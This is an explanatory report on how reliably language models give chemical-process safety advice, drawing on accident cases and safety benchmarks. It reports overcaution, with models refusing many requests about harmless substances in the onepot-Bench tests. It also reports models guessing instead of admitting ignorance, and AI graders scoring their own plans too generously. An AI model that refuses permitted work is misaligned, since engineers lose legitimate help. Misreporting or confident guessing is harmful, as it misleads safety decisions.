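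Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a safer temperature and it recommends 30 °C, because reactions run more slowly at lower temperatures. If the feed rate stays the same, the reactant arrives faster than the slower reaction uses it up. With 70% of the reactant unreacted, the peak temperature is 30 + 0.70 × 200 = 170 °C. The mixture would pass the boiling point and then the decomposition limit, which puts the process in class 4.

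Operators would see little sign of trouble. While the reactant builds up, the mixture gives off less heat than it should, so the cooling jacket has little heat to remove and the thermometer stays at 30 °C.

The time available for a rescue also shrinks. Engineers estimate how long a decomposition takes to reach its fastest rate with

time = (heat capacity × R × T²) / (q × E)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the rate of heat release at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which determines how much the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises. The time is 24 hours at 150 °C by definition. With an assumed activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, it is about 16 days at 110 °C and about 7 hours at 170 °C. Stoessel rates a runaway as improbable when people have at least 24 hours to recover control, and as highly probable when they have 8 hours or less.

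Boiling might still stop the temperature rise in the class 4 reactor at 120 °C, since the solvent carries heat away as it evaporates. Keeping the mixture at 120 °C instead of letting it reach 170 °C means removing 100 kJ per kilogram. If evaporating a kilogram of solvent takes 400 kJ, the plant has to handle vapour equal to a quarter of the batch's weight. In a milder example of Stoessel's, a 2,500 kg batch in class 3 gives off 203 kg of solvent vapour, enough to make about 5,900 cubic metres of air flammable if it escaped. The condenser in that example can remove 250 kW and the reaction produces 200 kW, so the condenser is adequate unless it has lost its cooling water too. Stoessel (2025) says in *Criticality classes for physical operations* that engineers must quantify the behaviour at the technical limit for classes 3 to 5.

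Cooling a reaction can make it more or less dangerous. In this example, 30 °C would be safer than 60 °C if less than 40% stayed unreacted, because at 40% the peak would be 30 + 0.40 × 200 = 110 °C, the same as at 60 °C. Guo, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* that, for slow or strongly heat-producing reactions, the peak tends to follow an S-shaped curve as the process temperature changes. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise the peak in one range and reduce it in another, so no general rule about cold reactors can establish whether cooling makes a particular reaction safer.

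Chemists can use a reaction calorimeter to measure how much reactant remains unreacted when the feed ends. They run the reaction at 30 °C and record the heat released during and after the feed. If 70% of the heat is released after the feed ends, 70% of the reactant was still unreacted at that point.

AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes a real accident that followed a similar sequence. A batch overheated to almost 50 °C, so the plant stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was below its required range, and then resumed the feed. When the feed was complete, the available cooling could not control the temperature, and the reactor exploded, throwing its top about 150 metres. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost the company £2 million. AIChE (2018) estimates that about 30% of the reactant had accumulated. Overcooling made the reactor more vulnerable, but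 this accumulation might not have been enough to cause the runaway without another heat source, such as steam leaking into the jacket.

Plants can guard against this with an automatic device that stops the feed when the reactor is too cold or too hot. Stoessel recommends both limits. In the illustrative plant, a lower limit of 50 °C would prevent feeding at 30 °C. But if 30 °C is already in the design basis, engineers will set the lower limit to match, which is one reason to place human review at the design data.

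### A halved heat of reaction and a scale-up error

Suppose a model gives the heat of reaction as 100 kJ/mol instead of 200, perhaps because it uses the heat per reactive group for a molecule with two such groups. The calculated ΔT falls to 100 K, and the calculated peak at 60 °C falls from 110 °C to 85 °C. The process stays in class 1, but a jacket sized from the wrong heat of reaction would have only half the cooling it needs.

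At 30 °C the same mistake is much more serious. The calculated peak is 30 + 0.70 × 100 = 100 °C, which is class 1, while the real peak is still 170 °C, which is class 4. An engineer who doubted the 30 °C advice and checked it with the model's heat of reaction would conclude that it was safe.

For a milder reaction, mistakenly halving the heat estimate could end the assessment at its first step. Under Stoessel's procedure, a process counts as having no thermal risk if the total temperature rise, including any decomposition, is below 50 K and no pressure builds up. A real rise of 90 K, miscalculated as 45 K, would meet the temperature criterion.

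Reaction calorimetry would show directly that the heat value is wrong. In *Revisiting Thermal Safety*, Nomen and Sempere name two other key techniques, differential scanning calorimetry and accelerating rate calorimetry. The first heats a tiny sample at a controlled rate and records the heat it gives off. The second tracks a sample as it heats itself with almost no heat loss, which helps locate the decomposition limit. These tests need little material. The instrument in Stoessel's class 5 example typically takes between 0.1 and 1 gram, and it detected a decomposition that released 2.5 times as much heat as the intended reaction.

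A scale-up error can occur even when every number is correct for the laboratory. Suppose chemists feed the reactant into a one-litre flask over 30 minutes, and a model copies the 30 minutes into the procedure for a 1,000-litre reactor. If the two vessels have the same shape, the large one has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. The illustrative reaction releases 400 kJ/kg in total, or about 220 watts per kilogram averaged over 30 minutes. If the plant's jacket can remove 50 watts per kilogram, the reaction would release heat more than four times as fast as the jacket removes it, and an operator who follows the procedure exactly will overheat the reactor even if no equipment fails. The feed should take at least 2.2 hours.

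Engineers need two measurements to find this error. A reaction calorimeter measures the heat released per kilogram over time, and a cooling trial with a harmless liquid in the real vessel measures how much heat the jacket removes. Repeating the flask experiment would not reveal the error, because it would only confirm that 30 minutes works in a flask.

### T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. No AI was involved, but the case is useful because investigators later measured a reaction hazard that the company had not known about.

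According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the two owners, a chemist, developed the process from patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The small reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The chemist reported no extreme release of heat, and the tests never went above 193 °C. In the Board's own tests, a second and much more violent reaction, between a raw material and the solvent, began above about 199 °C, roughly 6 °C higher than the chemist's tests had reached.

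T2 then moved to a 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9,300 litres). The first production batch released unexpected heat, and the company added cooling to that step. The reaction in the fifth batch ran away. T2 changed the recipe after each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to isolate the problem, and announced a successful start-up after the eleventh. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the investigators found no record of a new analysis.

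A design consultant had noted that T2 needed a HAZOP, but the investigators found no evidence that the company ever did one. T2 staff said that the other owner, a chemical engineer, had sized the pressure relief for the gas produced in normal operation. Earlier versions of the procedures had told operators to open the water valves fully if cooling was lost, but the version in use gave no instructions for that emergency, which would count as an omission in a language model's draft.

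On the day of the explosion, T2 was making its 175th batch. At 1:23 pm the operator reported a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The cooling system had no backup, so one blocked pipe or failed valve could have disabled it. The first reaction normally ran at about 177 °C, only 22 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts.

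A large vessel has much less surface for its volume than a flask, so it loses heat more slowly. The investigators therefore had the recipe tested in calorimeters that lose very little heat. In sealed cells, the second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300 °C a minute and burst the cells. They concluded that no relief device set at T2's 400 psig was likely to have saved the reactor once that reaction began. A disk set to burst at 75 psig would probably have vented the first reaction in time. Prach and Zhao put the process in class 5, which fits these events, though the decomposition limit they use does not come from the Board's report.

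A more thorough literature search might not have revealed the danger to T2. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board searched, it found little on making the additive except patents, which generally describe the chemistry and leave out the hazards. It found nothing published specifically on the process's reactivity hazards, although one 1960 patent suggested that the solvent could react slightly above T2's operating temperature. A language model given the same literature would have had plenty of text about how to make the product but only one hint about why it might explode. A calorimeter test on T2's own recipe would have shown the danger directly.

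Larger and better-equipped companies have missed runaways too, so a language model that leaves one out of a hazard study is repeating a mistake that people have often made. Morton International assessed the hazards at its New Jersey plant twice, five years apart, without considering a runaway reaction, and in 1998 a runaway there injured nine employees. In an earlier study, the Board counted 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people.

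### Chemical harm linked to AI advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3 mg.

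His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what answer ChatGPT gave him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The doctors thought the substitution he had read about was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, this is the same kind of error as applying a correct temperature to the wrong mixture.

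The AI Incident Database dates the hospital stay to 2024, and chatbots have improved since. In an informal one-person test in October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). None repeated the bromide error, but Illingworth found that their answers left things out.

Other reports give less detail. OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) records a teenager's fatal overdose after seeking advice on drug use from ChatGPT, which had at first discouraged it. OECD's *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (2024) describes recipe software that suggested a mixture of household chemicals that gives off toxic gas, and mentions no injury. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* describes a user who asked how to clean some bins,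 received similarly dangerous advice and recognised the danger.

All of these cases involve consumers rather than chemical plants. They show that people sometimes act on a chatbot's chemical advice, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens in industry or how often it causes harm. Incident collections are growing quickly, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. But a case can enter a collection only if somebody notices that AI played a part and reports it. Investigators who trace a plant's bad batch to a wrong temperature may have no record that the number came from a chatbot. They would need the conversation log, which the man's doctors never had.

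## Measured error rates on chemistry and chemical-safety questions

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often language models get chemistry wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, given to many models under the same conditions. Incident reports can't show this error rate, because nobody counts the questions the models answer correctly. On recent chemistry benchmarks, the best scores range from 96% correct to no better than a coin toss, depending mainly on what the questions ask for.

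These error rates quickly become outdated. For example, the test on chemical emergencies used only models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced many times.

### How to read a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. A model may decline to answer. The firm behind the test, which compares commercial AI models, calculates a hallucination rate as

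incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a late October rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Google's models guessed much less, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

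Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. Suppose a model with this rate answers 65 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 35, it answers about 21 wrongly and declines or partly answers the remaining 14. About a quarter of its 86 definite answers are therefore wrong, which is well below 59% but still high.

The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones equally. Combining the net score with the accuracy or the hallucination rate gives approximate shares of all the questions:

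| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. An engineer who wants ideas to check might accept that trade-off, but it shouldn't be accepted when looking up a number for a trip setting.

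The same hallucination rate can produce very different numbers of errors. If an engineer asks 100 textbook questions and the model knows 95 of the answers, a rate of 59% means about 3 wrong answers among the other 5. If the 100 questions concern the company's own mixtures and the model knows only 20 of the answers, the same rate means about 47 wrong answers among the other 80. These figures assume that the model guesses equally often on both sets, which nobody has checked for chemical plants.

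Comparisons over time also need care because the test changed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, though they haven't got worse.

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test for much the same reason that Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties for wrong answers. At launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer on difficult questions. Avoiding hallucination now counts for 5% of the firm's overall index of model ability, and factual accuracy on the same test counts for 10%.

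Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ greatly from independent ones. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure contradicts the 59%, because the models and measures are different. A plant that sees a hallucination rate in a supplier's brochure should ask what the supplier counted as a hallucination and what total it divided by.

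### Molecules, reactions and catalysts

General knowledge tests include little chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on chemistry alone. The three researchers work for onepot AI, which has an automated chemistry laboratory. They took the reaction questions from the company's unpublished experiments, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

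The easiest part is 800 questions about single molecules, such as a molecule's weight or number of rings. Claude Fable 5 averaged 96% at high effort, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable refused. Software or a model that reasons carefully can work out most of these answers from the molecule's structure.

Predicting whether a reaction will work is much harder. Wang and colleagues assembled 640 reactions of eight types, half of which had succeeded in the laboratory. They gave each model the reactants, the intended product and the conditions, including catalyst, solvent, temperature and duration. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. Opus 5 did no better with more reasoning, scoring 65% at low effort and 62% at high effort.

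A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, scored 76%. The comparison favored the regression, because Wang and colleagues had fitted it to the company's internal data, which the language models had never seen. But many plants also have internal data, and a plant with years of batch records may get better predictions from a modest statistical model of those records than from the most capable chatbot on the market.

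Most models other than the Claude models were too optimistic about whether reactions would work. On Suzuki couplings, a common way of joining two carbon fragments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored exactly 50%, the score it would have got by predicting success every time. Such errors matter more in a plant than in a flask, where a failed reaction only wastes time. If a reaction doesn't proceed in a reactor that operators feed continuously, unreacted material can build up, which made the 30 °C process so dangerous.

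In the last part, the researchers used 95 pairs of Suzuki couplings that were identical except for the catalyst, and only one reaction in each pair had worked. No model picked the better catalyst significantly more often than chance. With 95 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so a small real advantage could have gone unnoticed, but one large enough for chemists to rely on would have been clear.

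Newer models have replaced all of these. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that models carry out on a computer. This is good evidence of progress in scientific work, but the tasks don't test whether models can predict which untried reactions will succeed in the lab.

Wang and colleagues also counted refusals by asking 11 of the models how to make 282 substances, ranging from harmless compounds to chemical weapons. At high effort, Claude Fable 5 refused 39% of the requests about harmless substances, GPT-5.5 refused 7%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96%. Developers want models to refuse requests about nerve agents, but a refusal about an ordinary solvent is a nuisance and could push an engineer towards a more permissive but less knowledgeable model. A plant that handles toxic or explosive materials should therefore record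 refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Advice in a chemical emergency

The *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page manual from the US Department of Transportation, covers how far emergency crews should keep people from a spill, what crews should wear and how to contain the spill. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tests how much language models know of this guidance without the book. The benchmark covers 1,035 hazardous chemicals and has three tasks. GPT-4o had the best overall result and the best score on each of the three measures that the researchers emphasise.

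The first task was to convert one name for a chemical into another, using a sample of 100 chemicals. GPT-4o gave an exact match in 92.4% of conversions between formal notations, such as a formula and a systematic name. The rate was 68.0% when a conversion involved the four-digit UN numbers on transport placards or everyday names, which a driver is likely to use over the phone.

For the second task, models wrote advice on fire, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, compared each answer with the guidebook and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4o averaged 52.7%. A model whose answers were all partly correct would score 50%, so we can't conclude that 47.3% of GPT-4o's advice was wrong.

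The six models were particularly weak on numbers. When the guidebook's advice included a quantity, such as a distance of 330 feet, they gave a quantity of the right kind in only 20% of cases. The failures were omissions rather than hallucinations.

When a model did supply a number, Surana and colleagues calculated its relative error:

|guidebook value − model's value| / guidebook value

On average, GPT-4o's numbers were off by 2.0 times the correct value. ChemLLM, a smaller model trained specially for chemistry, averaged 120, mostly because it overestimated. The formula can score a dangerous underestimate as a smaller error than an overestimate. If the correct distance is 330 feet, advice to stay 990 feet away has an error of 2, while advice that no distance is needed has an error of only 1. Overestimates can waste time and stretch a crew's resources, but underestimates can kill people, so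 anyone who uses this measure needs to count underestimates separately.

The third task used 865 multiple-choice questions from online practice quizzes for people who handle hazardous materials. GPT-4o got 63.9% right. The six models averaged 75.6% on hazard communication and workplace safety but 46.5% on the more technical category that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

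All six models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The conditions were also unusually hard because the models had to work from memory. Surana and colleagues suggest connecting models to the guidebook as a next step. A current model given the right guidebook page would probably score much higher, but we can't tell from the 2025 results how much of the improvement would come from the newer model and how much from the page.

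### Recognising a hazard without a list of options

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so if one option is "the bottle is next to an open flame", the model only has to recognise the danger. A HAZOP team has to think of hazards without a list of options, and models have also struggled to do this in HAZOP experiments.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduced LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The open-ended tasks cover identifying hazards, assessing risks and predicting what would happen if something went wrong. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the structured questions but had no clear advantage on open-ended reasoning. The benchmark first appeared in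 2024, so the models tested are probably from GPT-4o's generation or the next.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured the gap more directly. The models received pictures from a laboratory robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about 164 tasks, some harmless and some so dangerous that the robot should refuse them. They then had to list the unsafe factors in each scene, explain the hazard and write a plan.

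GPT-5.2, from late 2025, got 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 92.0% for people with relevant training. On the open-ended part, it had a safety score of 53.7 out of 100, the highest of any model in the published results, while the trained people scored 87.3. The safety score averages ten different measures, so it doesn't mean that 53.7% of the plans were safe.

Some of those ten measures are more useful than their average. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors that human experts had listed, so it missed about three in ten. The older GPT-4o found only 33.1%. But only 41.8% of the factors that GPT-5.2 listed matched the experts' list. Some of the others may have been real hazards that the experts left out, but a reviewer would still have to read through many doubtful entries to find the good ones.

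GPT-5.2 noticed more than GPT-4o but was not more cautious. In scenes of moderate or high risk, it rated the danger too low 32.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate among the models, at 22.9%, and the human rate was 5.5%. This is the study's most worrying result for process safety, because a team that underrates a hazard may give it too few protection layers.

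Sun and colleagues also found that an AI grader can be too generous. GPT-4o scored its own plans at an average of 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of those plans agreed with the experts' plans. For the human participants, the two figures were 88.4 and 85.4%. Any benchmark that uses a language model as its grader, as the emergency-advice task did, may have a similar problem.

Two details of the method limit what we can conclude about particular models. GPT-5.2 helped to generate the tasks, which might have favoured it. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 without the explicit safety rules in the prompt, and both models' safety scores fell substantially. The scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a plant that writes different instructions will get different results.

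### Several readings near their limits

In all of these tests, the hazard is visible in one object or fact, but plant hazards are often combinations of conditions. A control system can easily compare each reading with its limit, yet the plant can still be in danger when several readings are just below their limits.

Occupational hygienists have a formula for one version of this problem. For substances that affect the body in similar ways, they divide each concentration C by its limit L and add up the results:

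E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

If E is above 1, the combined exposure is a concern even if no single substance exceeds its limit. Two solvent vapours, each at 60% of its limit, give E = 1.2.

For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) wrote 60 scenarios with invented sensor readings. In 20 of them a single reading exceeded its limit, in another 20 several readings were high but below their limits, and in the other 20 the model had to identify the type of hazard. Iqbal tested five models, all old or small by the standards of late 2026: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, and chat models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Each model answered every scenario six times, three with the readings in a table and three with them in prose, for 1,800 answers.

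When one reading exceeded its limit, the models almost always said so, with scores between 0.975 and 1.000. When several were elevated together, they usually went through the sensors one by one, found each within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe. In one scenario the readings, each shown with the limit Iqbal used, were:

| Measurement | Reading | Limit | Reading / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
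| Carbon monoxide | 56 ppm | 70 ppm | 0.80 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1,640 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 0.82 |
| Fine particles | 44 µg/m³ | 55 µg/m³ | 0.80 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 810 ppb | 1,000 ppb | 0.81 |

The ratios add up to 3.23, and the models gave no warning.

On the combined scenarios, scores for judging whether precautions were needed ranged from 0.000 to 0.208. Scores for recommending suitable action ranged from 0.000 for GPT-4o and Moonshot's model to 0.592 for DeepSeek's. Iqbal summarises these results as a consistent absence of warnings. That is too strong, because DeepSeek's model often recommended some of the right actions.

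The scoring also has problems. Iqbal acknowledges that the marking of hazard judgements was too strict, because a model could lose credit for putting its verdict and its reasons in separate sentences. As a basic check, Iqbal also scored whether the models correctly stated that each reading was below its limit. They scored between 0.000 and 0.292 on the combined scenarios, although Iqbal read the answers and found that they listed each sensor as within its safe range. Both findings can be right only if the automatic marking rejected many correct statements.

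The formula is also doubtful for some scenarios. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying oxygen, and fine particles irritate the lungs and damage the heart and blood vessels, so it isn't clear that an engineer should add them together, although opening a window would still be sensible.

I expect current models to do better, especially if the prompt tells them to consider the readings together, but Iqbal tested neither current models nor such a prompt. Where a formula applies, a few lines of ordinary software can calculate E every second, so a plant doesn't need a language model. The harder cases have no formula. In the resin reactor, the temperature might be 92 °C with an alarm at 95 °C, while the pressure is slightly up and the stirrer motor is drawing less current than usual. No alarm sounds, but together the readings could mean that the stirrer has come loose and reactant is building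 up.

### Why a plant's error rate will be different

The tests differ so much in what they count that averaging their scores would be meaningless.

| Test | Source | What it measures | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | Recall of facts, and guessing when the model lacks the answer | Late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| onepot-Bench 0 | Wang and colleagues | Properties of molecules, success of reactions, choice of catalyst, refusals | Up to mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5 |
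| ChEmREF | Surana and colleagues | Chemical names, emergency advice and exam questions, all from memory | 2024, including GPT-4o |
| LabSafety Bench | *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* | Hazards, risks and consequences in written and pictured laboratory scenarios | Probably 2024 to 2025 |
| LABSHIELD | Sun and colleagues | Hazards and safe plans in pictures from a laboratory robot | Up to late 2025, including GPT-5.2 |
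| Multi-sensor hazard test | Iqbal | Warnings and actions based on invented indoor sensor readings | Older or small, including GPT-4o |

A model's error rate at a plant depends first on the mix of questions it is asked. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of routine questions and 40% of questions about unusual reactions. At a plant where 5% of the questions are about unusual reactions, it will be wrong about 4% of the time. At a plant that develops new products, where half are, the same model will be wrong 21% of the time.

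The documents given to the model affect its error rate just as much. A benchmark score based on answers from memory understates the model's accuracy at a plant that supplies accurate, current test reports. It may overstate accuracy at a plant whose files contain superseded limits, because no public benchmark includes a particular plant's filing errors.

Benchmarks also usually count every wrong answer equally. A model that is right on 99% of 500 questions makes five errors. If all five are boiling points that engineers would look up anyway, they do little harm, but a single wrong decomposition temperature could be dangerous if it is used to set an alarm and a trip. An average error rate therefore can't establish that a use is safe unless somebody also checks which answers were wrong and what the plant would have done with them.

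Some of the most important facts about a plant are missing from every benchmark because only the company has them, or sometimes because nobody has measured them. If the laboratory has never heated the resin mixture until it decomposes, the only correct response to a question about its decomposition temperature is that somebody needs to run the test. Most of these benchmarks have an answer key for every question, so they offer little evidence of how often a model would say a test is needed.

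## What happens when language models write hazard studies

A HAZOP study written by a language model is hard to judge because, unlike a benchmark, it has no answer key, and nobody knows beforehand how many hazards there are to find. A mostly wrong worksheet can score high on some of the measures researchers have used.

### One row of a HAZOP

*Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) describes how a hazard and operability (HAZOP) team divides a plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) into segments called nodes. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature to produce deviations. If the safeguards against a deviation look too weak, the team recommends others.

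The table shows one row for the resin reactor and how each cell could go wrong.

| Cell | Sound entry | False entry | Possible omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More temperature during the feed | More temperature in a pipe that belongs to another node | Less temperature, which also lets unreacted liquid build up |
| Cause | The stirrer stops | The cooling valve fails open | The feed valve sticks open |
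| Consequence | Unreacted liquid builds up and then reacts all at once, which can burst the vessel | The batch takes longer | Flammable vapour escapes into the building |
| Safeguard | A trip closes the feed valve when the stirrer stops | A trip closes the feed valve at 105 °C | A relief valve sized for a runaway reaction |

The false safeguard is the hardest of these errors to spot, because the 105 °C trip is real and works as designed. If the feed valve sticks partly open, an independent shut-off valve that closes at 105 °C may well prevent an accident. But if the stirrer has stopped, a dangerous amount of unreacted liquid may already be in the vessel when the temperature reaches 105 °C, and closing the feed won't remove it. A reviewer therefore has to read the cells together to check that each safeguard works against the cause it is listed for.

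Errors also accumulate across a row. If a model gets the cause, the consequence and the safeguard right 70% of the time each, and the errors are independent, only about 34% of its rows (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) will have all three right.

### A worksheet that resembles the expert's

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* reports the most direct test on a chemical process. Lee, Park, Oh and Ma gave the same P&ID and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Each model wrote worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

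Only 19% to 37% of the four models' scenarios were valid, so a worksheet with 34 scenarios would contain between 6 and 13 valid ones. All four models still scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet. Gemini wrote the most, with an average of 34.3 scenarios per worksheet and 1.79 safeguards per deviation. Llama was the cheapest, at about one cent per worksheet.

The similarity score was an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's text that matches the experts' text, and recall is the share of the experts' text that the model's text matches:

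F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simplest way to score a model's text against an expert's is to count shared words. Suppose the expert writes "Cooling valve fails closed, so reactor temperature rises and the mixture decomposes", and the model writes the same sentence with "open" instead of "closed". Eleven of the twelve words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 92%. But the model's sentence is false, because a cooling valve that fails open cools the reactor more.

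More sophisticated scores compare meanings, but they can have the same weakness. Alimin and Schweidtmann found that a wrong relief-valve pressure scored about as high for similarity as the right one. HAZOP worksheets also share much standard wording, such as guide words, equipment names and phrases like "high-temperature alarm", so a worksheet for an entirely different reactor might look fairly similar to the experts'. A similarity score therefore means little until somebody has measured how high unrelated worksheets score.

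Scoring by similarity can also penalise a model for finding a real hazard that the experts missed, because the extra row matches nothing in their worksheet and lowers the model's precision. The problem is worse when the reference is a collection of past accidents. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) judges how plausible a generated scenario is by its resemblance to events in a voluntary reporting system. As the study acknowledges, those reports under-represent catastrophes, because they mostly describe events that people noticed and survived.

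Lee and colleagues also found that the safeguards were heavily biased towards procedures. Procedures depend on people, often the same person who is supposed to answer the alarm. In the earlier estimate for the resin reactor, a cooling failure got past both the alarm and the automatic shutdown once in 10,000 years. If a worksheet replaced the shutdown with an instruction to watch the temperature, an operator who was busy elsewhere would miss both the alarm and the rising temperature, so the instruction would add almost no protection. The estimate would then be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years.

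These four models are old, and current ones would probably write more valid rows. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, tried to improve a model's output with better prompts. They split the study of a portable water-treatment system into several prompts and gave the model worked examples. An expert on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. These criteria are better than similarity because coverage accounts for hazards the model left out. Fulford and colleagues present the method as support for the early stages of hazard identification and still advise caution in places.

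### Newer models and risk ratings

The best evidence on newer models comes from the car industry. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers describe what could happen if part of a car malfunctions in a given driving situation, then rate how often the car is in that situation, how badly people could be hurt, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a grade from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), or QM if ordinary quality control is enough.

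*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real industrial projects and set aside 1,000 for testing. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which a car accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and people nearby vary. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and gave each one three solved examples with every case.

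When they answered directly, the models scored at least 0.956 out of 1 on naming the people at risk. Their best score on connecting the malfunction to the harm in the situation described was only 0.200. Another language model did this grading, but Wu and colleagues checked 180 of its grades against those of certified engineers and found close agreement. They traced many of the errors to the models leaving out details critical to the scenario. For example, a model might describe a plausible collision without using the fact that the road was icy.

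The models' grades were also inaccurate. Wu and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each grade and gave the scores equal weight in the average, so a model couldn't do well by always choosing the most common grade. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261, where 1 is perfect. The models had particular trouble judging whether people could avoid the harm. Chemical engineers make a similar judgement when they decide whether an operator has time to respond to an alarm.

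The models made the most dangerous error more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. They graded 14.9% of the cases that belonged in A, B or C as QM when they answered directly, and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning. For cases in grade C, the highest in the collection, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. The equivalent mistake in a plant would be to rate a runaway reaction as needing no special protection.

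When one of the Qwen models wrote out its reasoning, its share of correct grades rose from 23.7% to 53.3%. But QM was the most common correct grade, so a model that chooses it more often can get more answers right overall while missing more of the dangerous cases.

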